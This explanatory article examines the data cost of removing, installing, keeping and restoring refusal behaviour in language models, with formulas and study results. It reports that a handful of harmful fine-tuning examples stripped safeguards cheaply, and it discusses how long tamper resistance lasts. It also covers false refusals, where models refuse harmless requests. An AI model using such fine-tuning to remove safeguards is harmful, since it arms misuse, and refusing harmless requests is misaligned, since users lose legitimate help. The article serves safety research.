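# The data cost of removing and restoring safety behaviour in language models

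## Safety behaviour and the four costs of changing it

Developers train large language models to respond safely to harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud or a weapon, mainly by refusing them. This learned response is called safety behaviour. A little further training can remove it, and a little more can restore it. Researchers have measured how much training each change takes, usually by counting training examples. These measurements are relevant to whether companies should publish models for anyone to download and alter. The counts are hard to compare because studies use different starting models, targets and definitions of an example.

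### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into stages. In pretraining, the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text and other material through the network, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge, some of it dangerous, but does not reliably refuse requests. When given a question, it produces a likely continuation of the text.

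Post-training comes next and takes less computing but a good deal of human labour. Developers may show the model prompts paired with the responses they want, which is supervised fine-tuning. Or they may let it respond and reward the responses that people prefer, which is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Refusal can come from either. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the supervised version as a formula. The training set $D$ mixes ordinary prompts and answers with harmful prompts and refusals, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

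$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\sum_{i}\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the response that the developer wants, and $y_i$ is its $i$-th token (a word or piece of a word). $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to the wanted response. Training on refusals to many harmful prompts therefore makes the model more likely to begin its response to such prompts with the opening words of a refusal. The same loss trains the model to imitate whatever responses the dataset contains, whether or not they concern safety.

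Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, describe safety behaviour as a kind of routing. Pretraining gives the model its internal representations of harmful content, and post-training directs them to a refusal instead of an answer. On this account, refusal training leaves the knowledge behind a refused answer in the weights. Someone who wants the answer has to change how the model responds, which is a smaller job than teaching it the subject.

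### Fine-tuning, and who can do it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports, or a shop might fine-tune one on its customer correspondence. Fine-tuning is called benign when the data are harmless and the purpose is ordinary.

Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For a matrix (a table of weights) $W$ with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, full fine-tuning can change a million numbers. LoRA replaces $W$ with $W + BA$, where $B$ has 1,000 rows and, say, 10 columns, and $A$ has 10 rows and 1,000 columns. Only the 20,000 numbers in $B$ and $A$ change, which saves memory and money but also limits how much the model can change.

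In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data and the provider trains the model on its own servers. If the model is closed, the customer never holds the weights, so the provider can test the result before the customer can use it. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the company tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories of unsafe output and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. OpenAI is now phasing out this service. According to its *Deprecations* page, on 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned, and from 6 January 2027 existing customers can no longer start new jobs. Google still offers hosted fine-tuning, and its tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows how to adapt Gemini 3.5 Flash, a closed model.

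An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list what the developer gives up by publishing. Users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model and retrain the model as they like, and nobody can recall the copies. A developer can publish a model's weights and also host the model. Thinking Machines put the weights of its model Inkling on a public site in July 2026 and, as Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), also offered the model for fine-tuning on its own service, Tinker. The Decoder noted that Tinker uses LoRA, which lets several customers' training runs share the same hardware. Other models and tools may already offer the same dangerous help as a published model, and Bengio and colleagues use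 the term marginal risk for the danger that a release adds.

### Attack success rate and utility

The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful requests and the model answers 6 of them. Its rate is 3%. If it answers 150 after some fine-tuning, the rate has risen to 75%. Guo and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Judge}(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x))=\text{unsafe}\big]$$

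where $H$ is the set of test requests and the bracket counts 1 when a judge marks the response unsafe and 0 when it does not.

The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple search for stock phrases, and the choice affects the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that a judge is an imperfect stand-in for the standard the tester cares about. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) reports that phrase-matching undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models, by amounts that differ from one model to the next. The number of attempts also matters, because a rate based on the most harmful of many responses to each request measures something different from a rate based on a single response. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to a medical trial that compares three-year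 survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Two laboratories can therefore both report 75% for models that are not equally unsafe.

Utility is a model's performance on ordinary tasks. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering school, university and professional subjects. If a model gets 680 of 1,000 questions right before fine-tuning and 646 after, it has lost 3.4 percentage points, or 5% of its starting score. Studies report losses both ways, and a limit of "10%" is stricter when it means 10% of the starting score than when it means 10 percentage points.

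Attack success means little without a utility score, because training can damage a model so badly that it stops refusing but also stops making sense, which is of little use to an attacker. A model can also fail in the opposite way, by refusing everything. Its attack success rate is then zero, and a multiple-choice test may not reveal the problem. To catch it, *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* counts refusals on 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones.

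### The four costs

The installation cost is the data a developer needs to give safety behaviour to a model that lacks it, such as a base model. The retention cost is the safety data needed to prevent the erosion of safety behaviour that may occur when a firm later fine-tunes the model for its own product. Adding examples of safe responses to the firm's training data is called safety data mixing. The removal cost is the data needed to make a safe model comply with harmful requests while keeping it useful. The restoration cost is the data that someone with a damaged copy of a model needs to return it to the safety behaviour it once had.

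Removal and restoration need exact definitions, because the dispute is mostly about them. Let $\theta_0$ be the safe model, $A(\theta)$ the attack success rate of a model and $U(\theta)$ its utility score. Let $T_r(\theta_0, D)$ be the model that results from training $\theta_0$ on a dataset $D$ with procedure $r$, where the procedure covers everything except the data. The removal cost is then

$$n_{\text{remove}}(t,u)=\min_{D,\,r}\Big\{|D| \;:\; A\big(T_r(\theta_0,D)\big)\ge t,\;\; U(\theta_0)-U\big(T_r(\theta_0,D)\big)\le u\Big\}$$

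It is the smallest $n$ for which some dataset of $n$ examples and some procedure raise attack success to at least $t$ with a utility loss of at most $u$.

Researchers choose different values of $t$ and $u$. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), for example, allows a model to lose a tenth of its starting score. The choice of $u$ can determine whether a run counts as a removal. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 100 harmless examples each. The attack success rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and its MMLU score fell by 13.6 points. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the attack success rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%, and the MMLU score fell by 4.6 points. If $t$ is 60% and $u$ is 5 points, only the Qwen run counts as a removal at 100 examples. If $u$ is 15 points, both do. The formula has no term for intent, so these runs can count even though neither involved an attacker or harmful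 data.

For restoration, start from a damaged model $\theta_1$ and ask for attack success to fall to a low ceiling $s$:

$$n_{\text{restore}}(s,u)=\min_{D,\,r}\Big\{|D| \;:\; A\big(T_r(\theta_1,D)\big)\le s,\;\; U(\theta_1)-U\big(T_r(\theta_1,D)\big)\le u\Big\}$$

The second formula looks like the first but has additional problems. Its value depends on how the model was damaged, because there are many possible $\theta_1$ for one $\theta_0$. A model that has only just crossed the threshold $t$ may need less repair than one trained far beyond it. The baseline for utility is also debatable. If utility is measured against the damaged model, a repair of the Llama model above could succeed and still leave it 13 points worse on MMLU than the original. $U$ should also include willingness to answer harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would count as restored.

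### Two meanings of "cheaper to remove than to restore"

The data needed to remove safety behaviour can be compared with the data needed to install it or to restore it after removal. People often confuse these comparisons when they say that safety behaviour takes less data to remove than to "restore", "put back" or "build". Suppose a developer used 20,000 examples to install safety behaviour in a model, an attacker removed it with 100, and a third party repaired the damaged copy with 20. Installation then took 200 times as many examples as removal, and removal took five times as many as restoration. Someone could correctly cite this model as evidence that attackers have the advantage or that defenders do.

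The best-known comparison is between removing safety training and installing it. *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) compares the 100 or fewer examples that undid safety training with the thousands or millions of data points that such training uses. Repair, however, can take fewer examples than the damage did. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring attack success back to zero in models that 100 harmless examples had broken. Their 100 is not strictly a removal cost, since nobody was trying to break the models with as little data as possible.

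The installation figures have a weakness too. They record how many examples developers used, but developers add examples for many reasons besides lowering the attack success rate. They also want to cover more languages and kinds of harm, avoid refusing harmless requests, and withstand cleverly worded prompts. An attacker who stops as soon as the model complies has a much narrower aim. A developer who used 20,000 examples may have needed only 1,000 to reach a low attack success rate.

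The order of the costs can also vary. If the invented repair needed 300 examples instead of 20, removal would need less data than both installation and restoration. Only measurement can show which case holds for a given model, and removal has to be compared with installation and with restoration separately.

### What a count of examples leaves out

Training examples vary widely in length. A one-line request with a one-line refusal might be 40 tokens, while Google Cloud accepts up to 131,072 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, in a single training example for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Ten examples can therefore total 400 tokens or more than a million.

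Training also passes over each example more than once. In one part of *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of AI agents that use tools, the researchers taught models to refuse using 80 harmful prompts paired with refusals and 80 harmless prompts paired with ordinary answers. They ran through the set three times and adjusted the weights after every eight examples, so the models saw 480 presentations of an example over 60 adjustments, or steps. The 80 refusals reused just eight short texts. A report could defensibly give the cost of this training as 8 refusal texts, 80 refusals, 160 examples, 480 presentations or 60 steps.

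Some sources give a share of the training set instead of a number of examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites an earlier finding that a training set with about 5% refusals is often enough for safe responses to about 95% of harmful prompts. Five per cent is 100 examples in a set of 2,000 and 10,000 in a set of 200,000, so the share doesn't show how many examples are needed unless the total is also given.

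The price of fine-tuning depends on the number of tokens processed. Together AI, which sells hosted fine-tuning, multiplies the number of tokens in the training set by the number of passes, and charges in a similar way for the data used to check progress. Its rate depends on the size of the model and on whether the customer chooses LoRA or full fine-tuning. Computing, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (individual arithmetic calculations), also grows with the size of the model. The same 100 examples take about ten times as much arithmetic on a model with 70 billion weights as on one with 7 billion. Casper and colleagues name tokens, steps, computing and effort as competing measures, and list the lack of a common measure as an open problem in the field. They also point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A large difference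 in the number of steps may therefore make little difference to the price.

Searching for a suitable example or procedure also takes labour, which published counts normally leave out because they describe only the run that worked. A repair that uses a single example may have required someone to sift a large pool to find it. Hossain and colleagues searched for procedures by running 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack in their main comparison, then keeping the most harmful result within their utility limit.

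An invented pair of runs on the same model shows how the units can disagree. The price is 5 dollars per million tokens.

| | Removal run | Repair run |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 100 | 20 |
| Average tokens per example | 200 | 2,000 |
| Passes | 4 | 10 |
| Examples per step | 8 | 4 |
| Steps | 50 | 50 |
| Tokens processed | 80,000 | 400,000 |
| Price of the run | 0.40 dollars | 2 dollars |
| Trials, including the one that worked | 40 | 1 |
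| Price of all trials | 16 dollars | 2 dollars |

Repair uses a fifth as many examples as removal and the same number of training steps, but it uses five times as many tokens, and its successful run costs five times as much. When the cost of failed trials is included, repair costs an eighth as much as removal. If someone had to read 5,000 examples to choose the 20 used for repair, however, repair would cost more, because the reader's wages would far exceed every other cost in the table.

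Some methods change safety behaviour without training. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes to repair a fine-tuned model by editing its weights directly, with the original safe model as the guide. The restoration formula covers only training, so it leaves out the cost of this repair, which is a copy of the original model and the work of the edit. Editing can also weaken safety behaviour, so the same gap exists for removal.

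### Why a published count is only an upper bound

The formulas for removal and restoration define a minimum over every possible dataset and procedure. Nobody can try them all, so experiments can only establish upper bounds on that minimum. If a researcher succeeds with 100 examples, the minimum is at most 100. Failing with 10 examples doesn't prove that the minimum is above 10, because a different 10 or a different procedure might work.

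Suppose one published removal uses 100 examples and one published repair uses 20. These figures don't show that removal needs five times as much data, because smaller sets might also work. The minimum could be anywhere from 1 to 100 examples for removal and from 1 to 20 for repair, so the ratio of removal to repair could be anywhere from 1 to 20 to 100 to 1. If a second team then finds a removal that needs only 12 examples, removal appears to need less data than repair. If a third team repairs the model with 5, the order reverses again, even though the model is the same and only the search effort has changed. If more people look for small removal sets than for small repair sets, removal will tend to appear to need less data for that reason alone.

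Published counts also cluster at the sizes researchers try, which are mostly round numbers. OpenAI's hosted service requires at least 10 training examples, so experiments on it cannot show whether fewer would be enough. Estimating results between tested sizes is risky because more data does not always have more effect. When Guo and colleagues gave a Llama model extra safety training and then fine-tuned it on harmless data, its attack success rate was 85.7% after 100 examples and 74.8% after 5,000. Changing the training procedure can matter more than changing the number of examples. Full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the ordinary Llama model's attack success rate to 75.4%, while LoRA with the same number of examples left it at 2.4%.

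The same problem affects claims of tamper resistance, meaning how much further training or editing a safeguard withstands before it fails. Designers of safeguards often report that a model withstood hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues report that the best safeguards last several hundred steps when outsiders test them. Examples and steps are different units, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but one would expect safeguards to fail sooner under outside testing because the designers' figure covers only the attacks they thought to try. That figure is therefore not a lower bound on the removal cost.

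The ratio of two published counts therefore doesn't measure the asymmetry between removing and restoring safety behaviour. A fair test would use one model, one judge and one unit of cost, with $t$, $s$ and $u$ fixed in advance. The people removing the behaviour and the people restoring it would get the same number of trials and equally large pools of examples to choose from. The test would still yield two upper bounds, but if they differed widely, the difference could not be attributed to one side having searched harder.

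## How little data removes safety behaviour

In 2023, researchers fine-tuned a commercial model on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and it then answered most of the harmful requests they sent it. Later experiments have removed safety behaviour from much larger models with similarly small datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safety behaviour, sometimes almost as much, although the results vary much more.

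### What counts as removal

Removing safety behaviour means changing a model's weights so that it answers plainly worded harmful requests while staying useful. Testers have to use requests that were not in the training data, because a model that had only memorised ten answers would still refuse other harmful requests.

Jailbreaking, or tricking a model with a cleverly worded prompt, does not change the model's weights. The user has to repeat the trick in every conversation, and a company that hosts the model can try to block it. If a model's safety behaviour has been removed, users don't need a trick with that model or any copy of it. Some experiments test a fine-tuned model only with specially worded requests, so their results combine the effects of the fine-tuning and the wording.

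Removing safety behaviour also differs from teaching a model a new dangerous skill. OpenAI tried both on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training cut refusals of unsafe requests to nearly 0%, while performance held up on benchmarks such as GPQA, a test of advanced science questions. Making the model better at biology and hacking took more work and required specialist datasets, some of which a novice would probably struggle to assemble. The team also assumed an attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. Even then, the model did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

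A single test score can reflect both the removal of safety behaviour and a gain in ability. On one set of biology questions, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the experts' baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement on their biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater ability.

### The 2023 experiments

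Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted service and Meta's open-weight Llama 2 7B Chat on their own hardware. Each training set contained 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. For the test, they wrote 330 other requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of responses that got a 5.

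| Harmful training examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

The ten-example run on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than 0.20 dollars. On Llama, ten examples amounted to five adjustments of the weights.

The number of examples needed to remove safety behaviour in the table depends on the threshold $t$. At 50%, ten examples were enough for both models. At 80%, ten were still enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the smallest successful set for Llama had 50. GPT-3.5 Turbo was already close to its maximum at ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's service accepts. The grading is stricter than that behind most attack success rates, since a response graded 4 does not count.

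The same team separately fine-tuned both models on harmless data. After training on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, and Llama's from 0.3% to 16.1%. After training on Dolly, a similar collection, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 4.5% to 23.9%, and Llama's from 0.6% to 12.1%. (The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions to the model.) These increases were much smaller than those caused by ten harmful examples, but they happened without anyone trying to weaken the models' safety behaviour.

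### Later counts and the safety gap

Other teams soon obtained similar results on larger models. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, which has ten times as many weights as the model above, for under 200 dollars of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues removed safety behaviour from some models with 7 to 9 billion weights using only 13 examples. Researchers have also reported removing it with a single example, and with no training at all (*Fool's Gold*, 2026). Where these methods work, the supply of data no longer limits an attacker, and it is more useful to ask what the model can do once it stops refusing.

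Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tried to measure this. They fine-tuned models on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers and compared each model before and after. Their measure of effective dangerous capability is a product:

$$E(\theta)=\text{accuracy}(\theta)\times\text{compliance}(\theta)$$

$$\text{safety gap}=E(\theta_{\text{removed}})-E(\theta_0)$$

For biology, accuracy is the share of correct answers on part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. Models rarely refuse its questions, because each one is harmless by itself. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests about biological weapons that the model answers. A model scores zero if it always refuses, however much it knows, or if it complies but gets everything wrong.

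The team tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95%. Removing safety behaviour barely changed accuracy, but accuracy rose with model size, from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. The gap between the original and altered models therefore widened with size. The same happened in a second family, Qwen 2.5.

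Suppose removal raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama. The gap is then $0.55\times0.90$, or about 0.50, for the small model and $0.85\times0.90$, or about 0.77, for the large one. The two gaps differ only because of the models' knowledge, which is the first factor in each product. A widening gap means an attacker gains more by removing safety behaviour from a larger model, but it doesn't mean that removal takes fewer examples.

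WMDP offers four answers to each question, so a model that knew nothing would get about 25% right by guessing and, at 95% compliance, would still score 0.24 on this measure. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that their figures may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than the harmless ones on the test.

Fine-tuning did some damage that the multiple-choice scores did not show. On harmless trivia questions that called for a written answer, the fine-tuned models' responses were typically 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals'. If $u$ is 10 points, the 51-example runs easily count as removals when utility is measured by multiple choice, but many do not when it is measured by the quality of written answers. The loss in written answers was smaller in larger models.

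### Deliberate and accidental removal

Dombrowski and colleagues distinguish an attacker who fine-tunes a model on harmful data from a well-meaning developer who fine-tunes it for ordinary work. If the developer accidentally weakens the model's safeguards, they may still publish the model or offer it as an online service, and someone else may misuse it. Many users of open-weight models have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a developer can weaken them by accident without having either.

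Harmful data does far more damage per example than harmless data. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026) used about 7,700 examples to train safety behaviour into a Llama 2 7B base model, which then gave unsafe responses to 3.3% of test requests. Fine-tuning this model on 100 harmful examples raised the rate to 64.0%. Fine-tuning it instead on 52,000 harmless Alpaca instructions raised the rate to 32.3%, and using 16,000 chat conversations with their summaries raised it to 29.7%. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found, in two other models, that training on school mathematics problems weakened safety substantially, but less than training on harmful data did.

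However, accidental losses can be much worse than that, as in the 100-example runs by Guo and colleagues. They also depend on the training procedure.

The way a model acquired its safety behaviour seems to matter too. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers used probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to give four models new safety behaviour. All four lost what they had gained after low-rank fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, one model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91. Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had Meta's safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. Meta's training was probably much more extensive, but the experiment does not isolate the cause of the difference.

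### Similarity between safety data and later data

Hsiung and colleagues studied whether the examples used in the original safety training explain why some fine-tuning data does more damage than other data. Companies seldom publish those examples, so the team trained its own safe versions of Llama 2, each on 52,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. The safety examples were the most similar to the data planned for later fine-tuning, the least similar, or chosen at random.

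To measure similarity, the team ran each example $z$ through a model and recorded the list of numbers $f(z)$ that the last layer produced at the end of the text. Two examples are similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction:

$$\text{similarity}(z,z')=\frac{f(z)\cdot f(z')}{\lVert f(z)\rVert\,\lVert f(z')\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The hypothesis is that similar examples use the same parts of the network. If so, fine-tuning on data that resembles the safety examples would change the weights that refusal depends on and overwrite the effects of safety training.

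The paper's headline figure is a difference of up to 10.33 percentage points in unsafe responses. This matches the result for a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 5,000 safety examples and then fine-tuned on chat summaries. The version with similar safety data ended at 80.3% unsafe responses and the version with dissimilar data at 70.0%. But they averaged 16.7% and 10.3% before fine-tuning, so about 6 of the 10 points may have nothing to do with how well the safety behaviour lasted.

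The model with 7 billion weights gives a cleaner comparison, because its versions started within half a point of each other. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the versions with dissimilar safety examples were 3 to 7 points safer than those with similar ones. After fine-tuning on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the version with dissimilar examples was 0.3 points safer when 1,000 safety examples had been used, but 2.7 points less safe when 5,000 had been used. The results are somewhat noisy, since in one harmless condition the random selection did 8 points worse than the most similar one. Similarity therefore seems to have a real but modest effect on accidental loss of safety behaviour, and there is weaker evidence that using dissimilar examples would hinder a deliberate attacker.

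Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a company offering hosted fine-tuning could compare a customer's data with the safety data used to train several models, and pick the model whose safety data overlaps least with the customer's. They also advise keeping safety data private, so that nobody can design fine-tuning data to resemble it.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of examples matters. Guo and colleagues compared harmless examples that conflicted strongly with safety, ones that conflicted weakly, and ones chosen at random, and found that all three sets broke their models to a comparable degree. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tries to find the damaging examples so that a developer can delete them before training. It looks for examples that would push the weights in the same direction as unsafe behaviour does. In its best reported result on computer code, the method ranked an insecure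 program above a closely matched secure one about 87 times in 100. These findings could both be true, since some examples may be worse than others even if a hundred of the milder ones are enough to break a fragile model.

### Whether larger or newer models cost more to strip

Most of the evidence on size suggests that larger models need less harmful data. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models from eight families, with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion weights. Each training set had 5,000 examples, of which either none or between 25 and 100 were harmful. Larger models generally became more harmful after the same exposure to harmful data. The effect was statistically significant but not huge. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.063 for each unit of log model size, or about 0.15 for a tenfold increase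 in size if the logarithm is natural.

This experiment measured the harm caused by a fixed amount of data, not the least data needed to cause a given amount of harm. A model that learns more from 50 bad examples would presumably need fewer of them to cross a given harm threshold, but the study did not search for that minimum. Bowen and colleagues also leave open whether safety behaviour is easier to remove from larger models or whether such models simply learn everything from fewer examples.

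Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions less susceptible. This may be because the smallest version was unusually easy to corrupt for its size. However, the version with 9 billion weights also withstood most of the fine-tuning methods that Zhang and colleagues tried, so differences between developers can outweigh differences in size. Why Gemma 2 differed is unclear, but Bowen and colleagues mention distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, as a possible cause.

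There is less evidence on whether removing safety behaviour from newer models takes more examples. The gpt-oss result shows that a model with OpenAI's then-latest safety training could lose its refusals and keep its abilities, but OpenAI published only a high-level account of the training that removed them, so the result cannot be compared with the counts of 10 or 51 examples. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), the research organisation FAR.AI reported removing the safeguards of DeepSeek-R1, a large open-weight reasoning model, without loss of response quality. The 2026 experiments described above mostly used models with 14 billion weights or fewer, several of them from families released in 2023 and 2024, so they are a weak basis for predicting how many examples it would take to remove safety behaviour from a leading open-weight model of late 2026.

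Larger models do need more computing power to fine-tune. Dombrowski and colleagues could not use their toolkit to fine-tune the Llama model with 405 billion weights on a machine with eight high-end chips, so they handled it separately. The 51 examples they used for the smallest model were still enough to remove the larger model's safety behaviour.

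## How much data it takes to add safety behaviour and keep it

In early experiments, 500 to 1,000 safety examples made a base model much less harmful, compared with the 10 to 100 harmful examples that removed safety behaviour from finished models. Keeping safety behaviour during later fine-tuning can take fewer than 100 examples if they are well chosen. Badly chosen examples can leave the model less safe than adding none, and even well-chosen ones can make it refuse harmless requests.

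### Adding safety behaviour to a base model

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuned base models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they took questions people had written to provoke bad answers from a chatbot, rephrased them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo write safe responses, most of them refusals.

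When trained without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000, which made up 2.4% to 4.8% of the training set. The model's ordinary abilities barely changed. It scored 77.2% on BoolQ, a reading test, with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

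Hsiung and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 on the same ordinary conversations but different numbers of safety examples, which allows a finer estimate of how many examples are needed. The table shows the share of harmful test requests that got an unsafe response. The safety examples for the two middle rows were chosen at random.

| Safety examples | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.3% | 71.0% |
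| 1,000 | 21.7% | 28.7% |
| 5,000 | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| About 7,700 | 3.3% | 9.0% |

The first 1,000 examples lowered the smaller model's rate by about 42 percentage points, and the next 4,000 by only 15. The number of examples needed therefore depends heavily on the target rate. For the smaller model, 1,000 examples were enough to get below 25%, but getting below 5% took the full set. The larger model was less safe in every row, though two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

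### False refusals and the balance with ordinary data

A false refusal is a model's refusal of a harmless request, often because the request resembles a harmful one. Bianchi and colleagues tested for this with 50 harmless prompts, such as a question about where to "shoot" a photo. The model trained on 2,000 safety examples gave needlessly cautious replies to more than half of the prompts. The team suspects that the training data contained too few harmless prompts of this kind.

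The amount of ordinary data also matters. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers expanded their set of harmful prompts from 50 to 465 and made 1,539 refusal examples from them. They kept the amount of general data the same, so its share of the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and false refusals nearly doubled.

They then kept the 1,539 refusals fixed and varied the share of general data from 10% to 60%. The model refused all 16 harmful test prompts until the share passed 30%, and 14 or 15 of them (87.5% to 93.8%) after that. That drop is only one or two prompts, but *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) reports the same trade-off with 4,000 safety examples and 4,000 to 20,000 general ones. In that study, more general data protected the models' other abilities but reduced the gain in safety.

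### What larger safety datasets buy

Developers seldom publish their safety data, so outsiders cannot tell how many examples it took to train a leading model to refuse. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) tested four models in *GR-SAP*, and only OLMo 2 came with its training data. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of false refusals, concentrates on base models because safety data is so seldom published. It also reports that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests, which shows that an official release may have had little effective refusal training.

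A larger set of safety examples can make safety behaviour last longer. Hsiung and colleagues fine-tuned their Llama 2 7B models on harmless Alpaca instructions. Afterwards, the version with 1,000 random safety examples gave 56.3% unsafe responses, about the same as the version with none (55.3%). The version with 5,000 examples gave 41.3%, and the version with the full set gave 32.3%. Before that fine-tuning, 1,000 examples had removed about two thirds of the unsafe responses, but hardly any of that gain remained afterwards. Versions with 1,000 examples chosen for their similarity or dissimilarity to Alpaca did somewhat better, at 48.3% and 45.3%, so the figures are noisy.

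Developers also need safety examples that cover the different ways people phrase requests. When Bianchi and colleagues trained models on safety examples written as questions ("How do I…?"), the models complied with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") more often than models trained on safety examples written as instructions. Mixing the two forms worked better than using questions alone. The team tested only direct requests and expected skilled attackers to find jailbreaks.

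### How safety examples enter a later training run

Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a safe model on 5,000 medical questions and answers, randomly mixed with 500 harmful requests paired with refusals. Training adjusts the model's weights after each small batch of examples. A batch of 16 would contain one or two safety examples on average.

Training on the medical examples shifts the weights towards better medical answers and may, as a side effect, make refusals less likely. If it does, the loss on the safety examples rises, and the next batches containing them shift the weights back towards refusal. A safety example has little effect while the model still gives the wanted refusal with high probability, because its loss is already low.

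Fang and colleagues write the combined objective as

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{safety}}, \qquad \lambda=\frac{r}{1-r}$$

where $r$ is the share of safety examples in the whole training set. Each $L$ is an average loss over its own examples, so $\lambda$ measures how much weight safety gets relative to the task. At a share of 10%, $\lambda$ is about 0.11, and at 30% it is about 0.43.

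### How large the share has to be

Fang and colleagues varied the share of safety examples in the training data from 0% to 30% and found that 10% was enough. Llama 3 8B's attack success rate on the WildJailbreak requests rose from 10.5% to 22.9% after mathematics training without safety examples. With a 10% share, the rate was 0.9% after training on school mathematics and 0.6% after training on harder problems.

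Increasing the share to 30% raised the rates to 8.1% and 4.5%. The researchers suggest that too much added data blurs the boundary between what the model should refuse and what it should answer, but they did not test this. OLMo 2 was safer to begin with, so it had less room to improve. Its rate on the same requests fell from 2.9% to 1.7% after school mathematics and from 3.0% to 1.4% after the harder problems.

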